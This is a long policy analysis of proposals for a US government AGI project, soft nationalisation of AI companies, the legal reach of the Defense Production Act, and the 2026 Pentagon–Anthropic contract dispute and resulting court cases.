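Some of these premises could be wrong without weakening the argument much. If AGI takes until 2035, The Project starts later. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) questions the assumptions behind AGI by 2027, but that is mainly an objection to the date. If China proved a weak competitor, the US government would feel less urgency, but a chief executive would still control a decisive weapon.

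Aschenbrenner's argument fails if superintelligence is not a decisive weapon. He says AGI will come to look more like nuclear weapons than like the internet. If it turns out more like the internet, the government has no special reason to take charge of it.

Aschenbrenner's prediction also fails if officials do not recognise the danger, or recognise it and choose a milder remedy. He infers that the country will get what it needs, but his history of the uranium committee shows that officials can ignore a need for two years. The Covid example also supports his case less than he suggests. Congress quickly spent a great deal of money, but the government paid private companies to make vaccines and did not merge them or take them over.

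Aschenbrenner writes that "in some sense, security alone is sufficient" to make a government project necessary. I think this is the weakest inference in the chapter, because a government can guard several competing companies at once, as it does with arms manufacturers. In AI 2027, too, guarding OpenBrain does not by itself give officials a share in running it. To justify merging the companies, Aschenbrenner needs his other arguments, that pooling chips and scientists protects the American lead and that competing companies cannot slow down together.

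*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner's essay, accepts his premises about spending, AGI and military competition but denies that a government takeover follows from them. This is logically correct. His best answer is probably that an arms manufacturer such as Lockheed needs a government to buy and fly its aircraft, whereas a company with superintelligence could use the technology itself.

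*Against Aschenbrenner* raises a different objection, that the forecast is "performative" because describing AI as a matter of national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears's argument that twentieth-century efforts to remove existential threats failed because the language of national security prevailed over that of humanity's common interest. This is a reason to worry about the essay's influence, but if the objection is correct, the forecast is more likely to come true.

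### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which contains 32 recommendations. The first of the ten that the Commission considered most important is that Congress "establish and fund" a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

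The first proposal would give the executive branch broad authority, and funding, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. A company is more likely to build a large data centre for the government if the government can commit for several years.

The Commission also wants the defense secretary to give a "DX rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two priority ratings for defence orders under the Defense Production Act. An electrical transformer factory with a full order book, for example, would have to fill a DX-rated order from an AGI data centre ahead of its commercial and lower-rated defence orders. But the rating is useful only while few orders carry it. If chips, transformers, cooling systems and everything else in the "ecosystem" have it, DX orders will compete with one another and with the few weapons programmes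 that already have the rating.

Despite its name, the programme is milder than Aschenbrenner's. It combines procurement with compulsory priority and involves no merger or public ownership. The recommendation does not specify a budget, an agency to run the work or any safety conditions. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in early 2025 that the project would have to use contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

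Even the project's goal is unclear, because the Commission describes AGI at two different levels of capability. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. AI 2027 places some of its most dangerous events between those two levels.

### The evidence about China

The Commission presents its evidence that China wants to lead the world in AI in a chapter of the full report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). A 2017 state plan, released two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's top player of the board game Go, set 2030 as the target date. The chapter also cites an estimate that the state had put over $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, before adding a further fund of $47.5 billion.

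The Commission finds that China is having "mixed success". The United States leads in advanced chips, total compute and AI models, and Chinese chipmakers are about five years behind in producing the most advanced logic chips in volume. The chapter also quotes researchers who found that most of China's guidance funds, which steer state-backed investment to favoured industries, fall short of their ambitions. None of these findings concerns AGI.

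Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". On the day the report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely criticised it mainly for giving little evidence of this. He found only a handful of references to AGI in its 793 pages, all in the recommendation that the United States should race to build it. To him, China's 2017 plan, which aimed at an AI industry worth about a trillion yuan by 2030, looked like ordinary industrial ambition. He compared the Commission's claim with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles that turned out not to exist.

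Lovely was careful not to rule out that China was racing, and the 2017 plan is weak evidence either way, since it predates ChatGPT by five years. He also emphasised the report's technical errors, such as its references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. These errors are embarrassing in a document that proposes a national AI programme, but they have little bearing on what China intends.

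According to Kuiken's account to Axios, he told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than they had thought. This reasoning does not depend on evidence of a Chinese AGI programme, so it does not really answer Lovely. Kuiken's colleague Randall Schriver said complacency worried him more than light regulation.

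This is an argument for insurance, and it is better than Helberg's. Intelligence agencies do miss things, and a programme that begins only after China has pulled ahead may begin too late. But the argument would justify an American project whatever the evidence showed, so it cannot settle how large the project should be or how much risk it should take. It also leaves out the possibility that Beijing would respond to an openly declared American race by starting its own. Lovely is more convincing than Helberg on the evidence that the Commission published, which supports the claim that China is a serious competitor in AI but not Helberg's stronger claim.

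Axios also asked about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, though he acknowledged that there were risks to confront along the way. American ownership would not help, however, if the government could not control the AGI.

### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

Kuiken defended the comparison by pointing out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme both worked through contracts with industry. But during the war the government owned the plants and was the only customer for a bomb, whereas today's AI developers, such as OpenAI and Google, have their own data centres and a huge civilian market.

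According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, the Manhattan and Apollo programmes each cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. That is roughly the yearly investment promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture, alone. In 1942 the government had to create an industry because no company would have built a bomb. Private investors are already funding AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so the case for a government project has to rest on something other than money, such as security, electricity or control.

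Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that the US government hid part of the Manhattan Project's funding from Congress and the cabinet, and gave the project's head, General Leslie Groves, a top priority rating for claiming scarce materials. The Commission's DX rating is a modern version of this. Nobody in this debate wants to repeat the secrecy towards Congress, and Aschenbrenner explicitly warns against it.

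### The Apollo alternative

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept that the United States needs to lead in AGI but think the Commission chose the wrong model. They prefer Apollo because it was public, led by civilians and useful to many industries, whereas the Manhattan Project was classified, led by the military and aimed at a single weapon. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.

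They disagree with Aschenbrenner mainly about what AGI is. They call the idea of a "wonder weapon" that brings decisive advantage by merely existing "dangerous and misguided". They regard AGI as a general-purpose technology and, following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, argue that national power comes from spreading such a technology through the economy rather than from inventing it first.

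The proposed programme has seven parts. It would spread AI through education and advice to small businesses, build civilian applications in areas such as health care, and fund technical approaches that companies neglect. It would also pay for safety and security research, assemble national datasets, expand energy production (especially nuclear power), and use diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating. Little of this involves the government building AGI, and no companies would have to merge.

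Chessen and Martell agree with Aschenbrenner that China is better than the United States at building things quickly. China planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and adds five times as much generating capacity a year as the United States. Aschenbrenner concludes that Washington must mobilise, but Chessen and Martell think the United States might lose a contest of giant construction projects and should compete over the use of AI instead.

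Public trust is another reason for openness. By their count, nuclear power killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, and they attribute its decline there to its association with bombs and invisible radiation. An AGI programme run in secret by the military could frighten people in the same way.

However, the proposal has difficulty dealing with the risk of theft. Chessen and Martell write that attempts to lock up AGI knowledge will probably fail, but they also call expensive models "critical national assets" that need protection from theft. An open programme could publish its research and guard its weights, which may be what they intend, but Aschenbrenner's main worry is the theft of research secrets as well as weights. Apollo is also an odd symbol of peaceful science, because the United States undertook it to beat the Soviet Union to the moon.

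### The allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. His paper appeared online in July 2025 but dates from September 2024, so it is not a response to the Commission. He models the project on the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds under American leadership while allied countries share the costs and get access in tiers. He admits the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

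Belfield describes five phases. The partners first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance. They then build a cluster and train one frontier model, with thorough safety tests. If that works, they pay for a larger cluster, and every year or two they decide whether to expand again. In the fourth phase, the project absorbs the remaining private efforts, because chipmakers sell their best chips to it first, or even exclusively. The last phase is a set of agreements with adversaries, with monitoring modelled on arms control.

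Belfield's proposal starts more gently than a takeover but ends up nearly as centralised. He says he would not ban private training runs, but a company without the best chips cannot do a frontier run. He acknowledges that the number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one.

Allies would bring Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from countries such as France. They would be consulted but would probably have no vote, since Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions. Their power would come mainly from being able to leave or refuse to join. He also thinks that having so many participants would make it hard to plan a surprise attack in secret, which might make China less afraid of the project.

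Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities, such as legitimacy and feasibility. The allied project comes first on five, second on security and last on feasibility. The private and national projects tie when their ranks are added up, though this is a crude measure. He ranks the national project first for security but last for peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse.

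He considers nationalisation or a fully state-run project "very unlikely". Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions, and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political resistance. The government has little recent experience of running large enterprises, and it would need engineers and managers who were willing to work on the project. Technology companies also make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so stopping them from profiting from AI could bring down the stock market.

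These reasons are persuasive for a calm period in which the companies are thriving, but less so for the financial collapse that Schneier and Sanders have in mind. Belfield's remark that the US government has had little interest in nationalisation for decades is also slightly dated, now that it owns about a tenth of Intel.

Belfield's deeper disagreement with Aschenbrenner is over whether AI will feel like a sudden emergency. Governments borrowed heavily for the world wars and Covid, but have refused to borrow trillions for clean energy. Aschenbrenner expects AI to look like the start of the Covid pandemic in March 2020. Belfield expects it to look more like climate change, a long-term problem that the state handles by encouraging private investment. Belfield's version seems more likely if the danger builds gradually, with no single shock.

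| Proposal | Who does the work | What the government supplies | Rival American companies | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Joint venture of AI developers, cloud companies and the state | Security, command and trillions of dollars | Merge at the start | Close partners |
| USCC's programme | Companies under contract | Multiyear funding and top priority for supplies | Not specified | Not specified |
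| Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style programme | Companies, researchers and public bodies | Research money, data, energy and education | No merger | Not specified |
| Belfield's partnership | One US-led project with companies as partners | Shared funding, sites, energy and security | Absorbed gradually through the supply of chips | Contributors with a voice |

### What Washington has built so far

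The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, comes closest to these proposals. The order compares it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It instructs the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train AI models for science on that data, and use AI agents to automate research.

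The order sets up a programme for using AI in science. It does not make AGI the goal, merge any companies or give the government a say in what companies train for other customers. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission depends on what Congress gives the department. Of the proposals, the mission most resembles the part of Chessen and Martell's plan on national datasets, but it does not include the education or the help for small businesses.

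Genesis does bring AI companies closer to the security state. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wider push, through the administration's AI Action Plan and a 2025 budget law, for the national laboratories to work with frontier developers. These laboratories built the atomic bomb and still support the American nuclear arsenal. CSIS sees opportunities for defence research, and adds that entangling the companies with the laboratories has important implications for national security. If Aschenbrenner is right about security, such partnerships could eventually give officials a reason to impose their own rules on the companies, which would be a slower route to state control than the one he described.

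No AGI programme of the type the Commission wanted has received public funding, as far as the open record shows. A secret one is conceivable, but it would be hard to hide a project that needed the leading companies, their chips and a large share of the country's new electricity.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard that runs to May 2026, judges that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but that most of his political ones had not. It reports that the companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the Defense Production Act had not been used for such a project. Scorecards like this are partly compiled by machine, and their verdicts on technical progress need checking. The political entries are easier to trust, because a merger of OpenAI with Google DeepMind would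 have been widely reported.

His deadline runs to 2028, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. But he argued that rapid progress in AI would bring the government in. If the scorecard's pattern holds, and the technology keeps to his timetable while The Project is delayed, that would count against his argument, because slow technical progress could not explain the delay.

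## The forecast of soft nationalisation and the legal powers behind it

Aschenbrenner's Project may come late because the US government has easier ways to gain control over AI companies. In 2024 Deric Cheng and several other AI governance researchers replied to his essay with a different forecast. They expected the government to gain this control one policy lever after another as its security worries grew, a process they called soft nationalisation. They thought combinations of levers would be enough in nearly all scenarios, and that the government would turn to total nationalisation only as a last resort.

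The forecast starts from the fact that American governments have treated military and technological superiority as a top priority for decades. Private American companies lead in AI, which is likely to matter a great deal for weapons and hacking, so officials will want more say over those companies. Cheng and his co-authors also infer that the US government will not slow frontier AI without an agreement that includes China. This is a riskier prediction than the main one, because a single unilateral pause would refute it.

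They thought total nationalisation unlikely partly because American officials credit private competition with the country's lead and would hesitate to end that competition. They also cited the cost, since Nvidia alone was then worth $3 trillion. Google and Meta had built their long-term plans around their AI laboratories, so the government could not easily buy a laboratory without damaging the rest of the company. This applies less to OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no older business to damage.

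### From reporting rules to a buyout

The forecast lists thirteen sets of levers under four headings. Each set runs from fairly ordinary regulation to something close to a takeover.

| Heading | A mild lever | A severe lever | A precedent the authors cite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management and governance | Government access to monitoring data | Merger of the main laboratories into a federal agency | Government appointments at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 |
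| Control of training, customers, uses and compute | Reports on large training runs | State ownership of the main computing clusters | Approval of new drugs by the Food and Drug Administration |
| Security and containment | Clearances for key researchers | Compulsory government employment | Travel restrictions on Manhattan Project scientists |
| Finance and ownership | A stake of 10 to 25 per cent | A full buyout | The railway company Conrail, 1976 |

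The US government has since used two of the financial tools in other industries, by taking a stake in Intel and a golden share in U.S. Steel. Neither company develops frontier AI, so these deals show only that the government is now willing to use such tools.

Cheng and his co-authors invented three scenarios, none of which they call likely, to show how the levers might combine. In the mildest, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away American researchers with huge salaries, and Washington restricts researchers' travel and stations liaison officers in the laboratories. In the second, set in 2029, Chinese progress on drone swarms leads Washington to demand board seats, security clearances and permits for advanced chips. The government buys a company outright only in the most severe scenario, set in 2035. That company is a biotech start-up, not a frontier AI company, and its AI can design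 viruses to target particular ethnic groups.

Answering a sceptic, they argued that Washington can control frontier AI without owning it, and that it probably wants only certain kinds of control. It could direct how the military uses AI and deny the technology to China, while leaving commercial products mostly alone. Ownership would add legal and political difficulties for little extra benefit. This argument is persuasive as long as officials care mainly about particular uses, but less so if they come to fear the model itself, as the White House does in AI 2027, because they would then also need a say in the company's research.

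### What the Defense Production Act allows

The merger in AI 2027 and Ackerman's confiscation plan both rely on the Defense Production Act. The original Act might have supported something like them, at least if the government paid the owners, because one of its seven titles let the president requisition property. But Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with the powers over prices, wages, labour disputes and consumer credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

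Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three remaining titles of the Defense Production Act. Title I, the part that can compel an AI company to act, lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders, make companies accept them, and allocate scarce supplies.

Title III authorises loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy. In October 2026 Trump invoked it for oil production and refining (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, 2026). A president could presumably use the same incentives for data centres or the power plants that supply them, but Congress controls the money, and subsidies and purchases above $50 million normally need an act of Congress.

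Title VII includes the power to collect information from companies. Biden used this power to require developers to report on their largest training runs, as well as on safety-test results and model weights. The requirement did not give officials any power to stop a training run.

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse. Congress then extended the Act to September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a draft stopgap spending law, proposed moving the expiry date to 11 December, and Trump signed a stopgap in September. He was still using the Act in late October, so Congress had evidently renewed it. A government that based a ten-year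 AI programme on the Act would need Congress to renew it repeatedly.

### One order, from issue to court

Suppose the Defense Department wants to use a model made by Larkfield, the imaginary AI developer. It places a "rated" order, a contract or purchase order with a priority rating, under a system the Commerce Department runs. Larkfield must normally accept the order and fill it before its ordinary customers' orders. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Government's Power to Direct Priority of Deliveries* (2021) explains that if two orders with the top rating, DX, conflict, the one with the earlier delivery date goes first, regardless of which arrived first.

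Larkfield can refuse an order that it cannot fill on time, but it must give the earliest date when it could. An ordinary customer, such as a hospital chain, cannot claim damages if Larkfield delays its order to fill the government's, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2001). The government pays for what it buys. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, regards the government's power to put its orders first as well established, including for software. He wrote the analysis in February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening to use the Act against Anthropic.

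Now the department asks for most of Larkfield's chips so that another company can train a larger model. A cloud company would have little ground for refusing, because its business is renting out chips. Larkfield would have stronger ground, because it uses its chips for its own models and the regulations let a company reject an order for a service it does not perform. But the Commerce Department can direct a company to accept such an order anyway.

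The government could also use its power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. It used this power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War, but has seldom used it since, except for medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Nobody therefore knows how a court would treat an order that takes computing time from one AI developer to benefit another. The single national projects in AI 2027 and in Hastings-Woodhouse's account depend heavily on this power.

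Next, the department demands Larkfield's model without the contract clause that forbids customers to use it for mass surveillance. Government lawyers would argue that this is an existing product on new terms, because the weights and capabilities are unchanged. Larkfield would reply that its restrictions are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks both arguments are serious, though the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

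Finally, the department orders Larkfield to retrain the model so that it stops refusing military requests. This looks much more like a demand for a new product. Some federal agencies believe the Act lets them order products that a company does not ordinarily make, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, argues that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The Act's definition of "services" gives the government some support, because it includes developing critical technology. A court might still apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear words from Congress before agencies claim vast powers. The Supreme Court recently used that doctrine against Trump's emergency tariffs.

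The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI was relying on an old procedural statute, but the Defense Production Act expressly allows some compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position against Larkfield. Larkfield could also argue on free-speech grounds that its choices in training a model are editorial and that the state cannot force it to express values it rejects, though courts have not settled that question.

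Disobeying an order can be a crime, so Larkfield would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend the order at once, which judges can sometimes do within days. But many disputes would never reach a judge, because a company may prefer a quiet compromise to a fight with a powerful customer. Baker has pointed out that the government can get results from a power it might have without using it. This supports Cheng and his co-authors, since the government can use an uncertain law to put pressure on companies as long as nobody tests it in court.

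### Seizure and compensation

An order for services leaves the company in its owners' hands. If the government took the company or its data centres, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution would require "just compensation", usually market value. Belfield argued that this would be an enormous sum for the largest AI companies. The amount would also be hard to set if the threat of seizure had already lowered the share price. Frontier model weights would be even harder to value, because nobody regularly buys and sells them.

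Offering compensation would not by itself give a president the authority to seize an AI company. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most US steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not do so without a law from Congress. The Defense Production Act then included a requisition power, but the government considered that procedure too slow for the emergency. Congress dropped the power a year later, so a president who seized an AI company by decree today would have less support in the Act than Truman had.

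*Youngstown* limits what a president can do without Congress. Congress could pass a law to nationalise AI companies, and the main constitutional problem would then be the cost of compensating their owners. Another statute, on war materials, already allows the president to take over a factory in wartime if its owner refuses government orders, according to PolicyRisk's *Procurement of Ships and Material During War* (2026). It is doubtful that this statute covers data centres, and the president could not use it in a peacetime race with China.

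### Researchers can resign

The president's priority power, set out in the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders*, does not cover "contracts of employment". The president can use it to make Larkfield accept an order, but not to make its researchers stay.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a former employee of a frontier AI company, explains why this might matter more than the case law. AI developers have no fixed recipe for a better model. Much of what they know is in the heads of a few people, many of them already rich and committed to a particular view of how AI should develop. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each and, by early 2026, had still not caught up.

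In jhallard's thought experiment, the government forces Anthropic to remove its model's refusals. Staff work fewer late nights and the job takes twice as long as usual. A few senior researchers leave, investors start to worry about political risk, and the company can no longer easily raise money for the chips it has promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats and ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind.

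This is an informed story, not evidence that things would go this way. Its outcome depends on where the researchers could go. If the US government puts pressure on one company, its researchers can move to a nearby competitor. If the government imposed the same terms on every American developer, researchers who wanted to leave would have to go abroad, work on open-weight models or quit the field, so many would probably stay. A merger into a single project could therefore lose fewer people than a campaign against one company, though it would also remove the competition that jhallard thinks keeps American developers fast.

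He acknowledges a second weakness in his argument. AI companies are trying to automate their own research, and a company that depends on 15 executives is much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. The government might therefore do best to wait until the research is automated. Waiting would fit a forecast of gradual control, but it would mean that the staff's power to resign is only a temporary protection.

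### The R Street objection

Cheng and his co-authors describe soft nationalisation without recommending it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks it is hardly better than the hard kind. In June 2026 he argued that state ownership, minority stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" all rest on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competing companies. He thinks markets show which ideas work, whereas officials with a stake in AI would have to choose which companies and technical methods to support. He expects such political choices to make the industry stagnate.

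Thierer argues from history that state control of important technologies, particularly communications, harmed competition, innovation and free speech. James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, gives a more specific example in *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, published in The Hill. According to the group's summary, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's nuclear programme after the Second World War, put weapons ahead of civilian electricity. An AI project under military direction could easily make the same choice.

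Schneier and Sanders cite nuclear power, along with telecommunications and spaceflight, as a success of public research institutions. Both sides can cite nuclear power as support because they judge it by different standards. The state invented the technology quickly, but its military priorities may have delayed the civilian benefits. The example is a reasonable warning about a single national project, but it is much weaker evidence about a government that owns a tenth of a company and has no say in its research.

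Thierer's "soft nationalisation" is also narrower than Cheng's. He means shareholdings and profit-sharing, whereas most of Cheng's levers are rules about security, customers, training and use. Thierer accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulation, so his objection does not cover every one of those rules.

The best reply to Thierer is that a tax will not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, such as one that helps people attack power grids. If one careful developer delays such a model, a competitor can release its own and take the customers, and only a state can impose the same limit on both. The state may also need to compel companies to disclose test results. The disagreement is then about whether rules for a handful of frontier developers still count as "generally applicable". Thierer has a stronger case against government shareholdings, because a government that profits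 from a company's sales has a reason to regulate its products leniently.

### What would count against the forecast

The forecast, as its authors state it, is very hard to refute. They count government contracts and reporting duties as levers, so almost any news from Washington seems to confirm it. Readers objected that most industries face a good deal of regulation but nobody calls them softly nationalised, and the authors conceded that the term "breaks down on a case-by-case basis". They also allowed that total nationalisation might eventually happen, after three to five years in which officials caught up with researchers' worries. Because the forecast gives no dates or probabilities, even a takeover could be consistent with it.

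A fairer test would be whether controls grow as AI becomes more capable, counting only those that a company cannot refuse. By that standard, the forecast has had some setbacks. Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule. His administration threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and then, Lawfare reported, apparently dropped the idea in favour of a different measure.

In April 2026 a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill to renew the Act for five years while narrowing Title I. Under current law the president can use the priority power if he considers it necessary for national defence and finds that the material is scarce and essential. The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. As of August, the Congressional Research Service had found no matching Senate bill. The change might not restrain a determined president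 much, since he declares national emergencies himself, but it would reduce his power at a time when, under the forecast, it would grow.

The forecast would clearly fail if, by the end of 2028, AI systems had become much more dangerous but the binding controls on their developers were no stronger than in 2024. It would also fail if the US government merged or seized the companies in a sudden emergency, having hardly tried milder measures. The forecast could also be right about the outcome but wrong about the cause, if the government ends up controlling AI companies because it wanted the money. Cheng and his co-authors say that national security will drive the process, but the public shareholdings that Trump and Bernie Sanders discussed in June 2026 were largely about sharing the profits.

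## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic arose from a contract dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed, but Anthropic would not permit two uses. In 2026 the dispute led to a presidential ban, a formal finding that the company was a security risk, and lawsuits in two courts, which reached opposite results.

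The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but most of the events she describes were undisputed.

### The contract and its two exceptions

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, started using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The department's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

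Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not see what military users asked Claude to do.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

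Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic believed that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law did not satisfy the company because it was worried about surveillance that might be legal. Amodei also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

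Hegseth's reason was that no supplier should have a veto over the armed forces. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. This is the Pentagon's best practical argument, because no commander would want an operation to depend on a phone call to a software company. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

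Amodei publicly accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The disagreement was therefore about whether a supplier may refuse, in advance and in writing, to sell its product for particular purposes, which is a narrower question than either side's rhetoric suggested.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

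The two threats were incompatible, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential. People do make incompatible threats in hard negotiations, but as Lin later pointed out, it is hard to believe that Hegseth saw the company as a likely saboteur when he was also considering forcing it to work for him.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. Departments that relied on it, such as Defense, had six months to phase it out. Trump wrote that if the company was unhelpful in the meantime, he would use the full power of the presidency against it, with "major civil and criminal consequences".

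Hegseth's own post went further in one respect. As well as ordering the designation, he barred every military contractor, supplier or partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order would stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

### What the bans threatened to cost

Several agencies blocked Claude within hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two statutes. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

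More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

The Pentagon agreement averaged at most $100 million a year, so even a loss of $2 billion would be at least twenty times as much. The government's main leverage was its ability to frighten away Anthropic's other customers.

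These figures are Anthropic's own forecasts, and the company had a reason to make them large. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave that little weight because she had suspended the bans by then. Because of the suspension, the cost of the full measures is unknown.

### Two courts, two definitions of risk

Anthropic sued on 9 March in both San Francisco and Washington. It needed two cases because the government had relied on two legal authorities that a company must challenge in different courts, as Thubron explains in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

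On 26 March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures challenged in her court. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her as saying that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude". Her August judgment made the result permanent on several grounds.

On free speech, Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. Michael's memo justifying the designation had complained that the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that officials had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice of the accusations and no chance to answer them.

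The designation also failed under the statute itself, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a military system. Lin wrote that Congress had covert attacks in mind, not a company arguing openly about its contract. Hegseth also had not shown that he had considered milder measures, which the law requires. The government conceded that he had no legal basis for his order to contractors.

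The factual case against Anthropic shrank as the lawsuit went on. Michael first warned that the company might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before it is installed. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin answered that the department decides whether to install future versions.

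Lin ruled only partly in Anthropic's favour. She rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government and on 8 April refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

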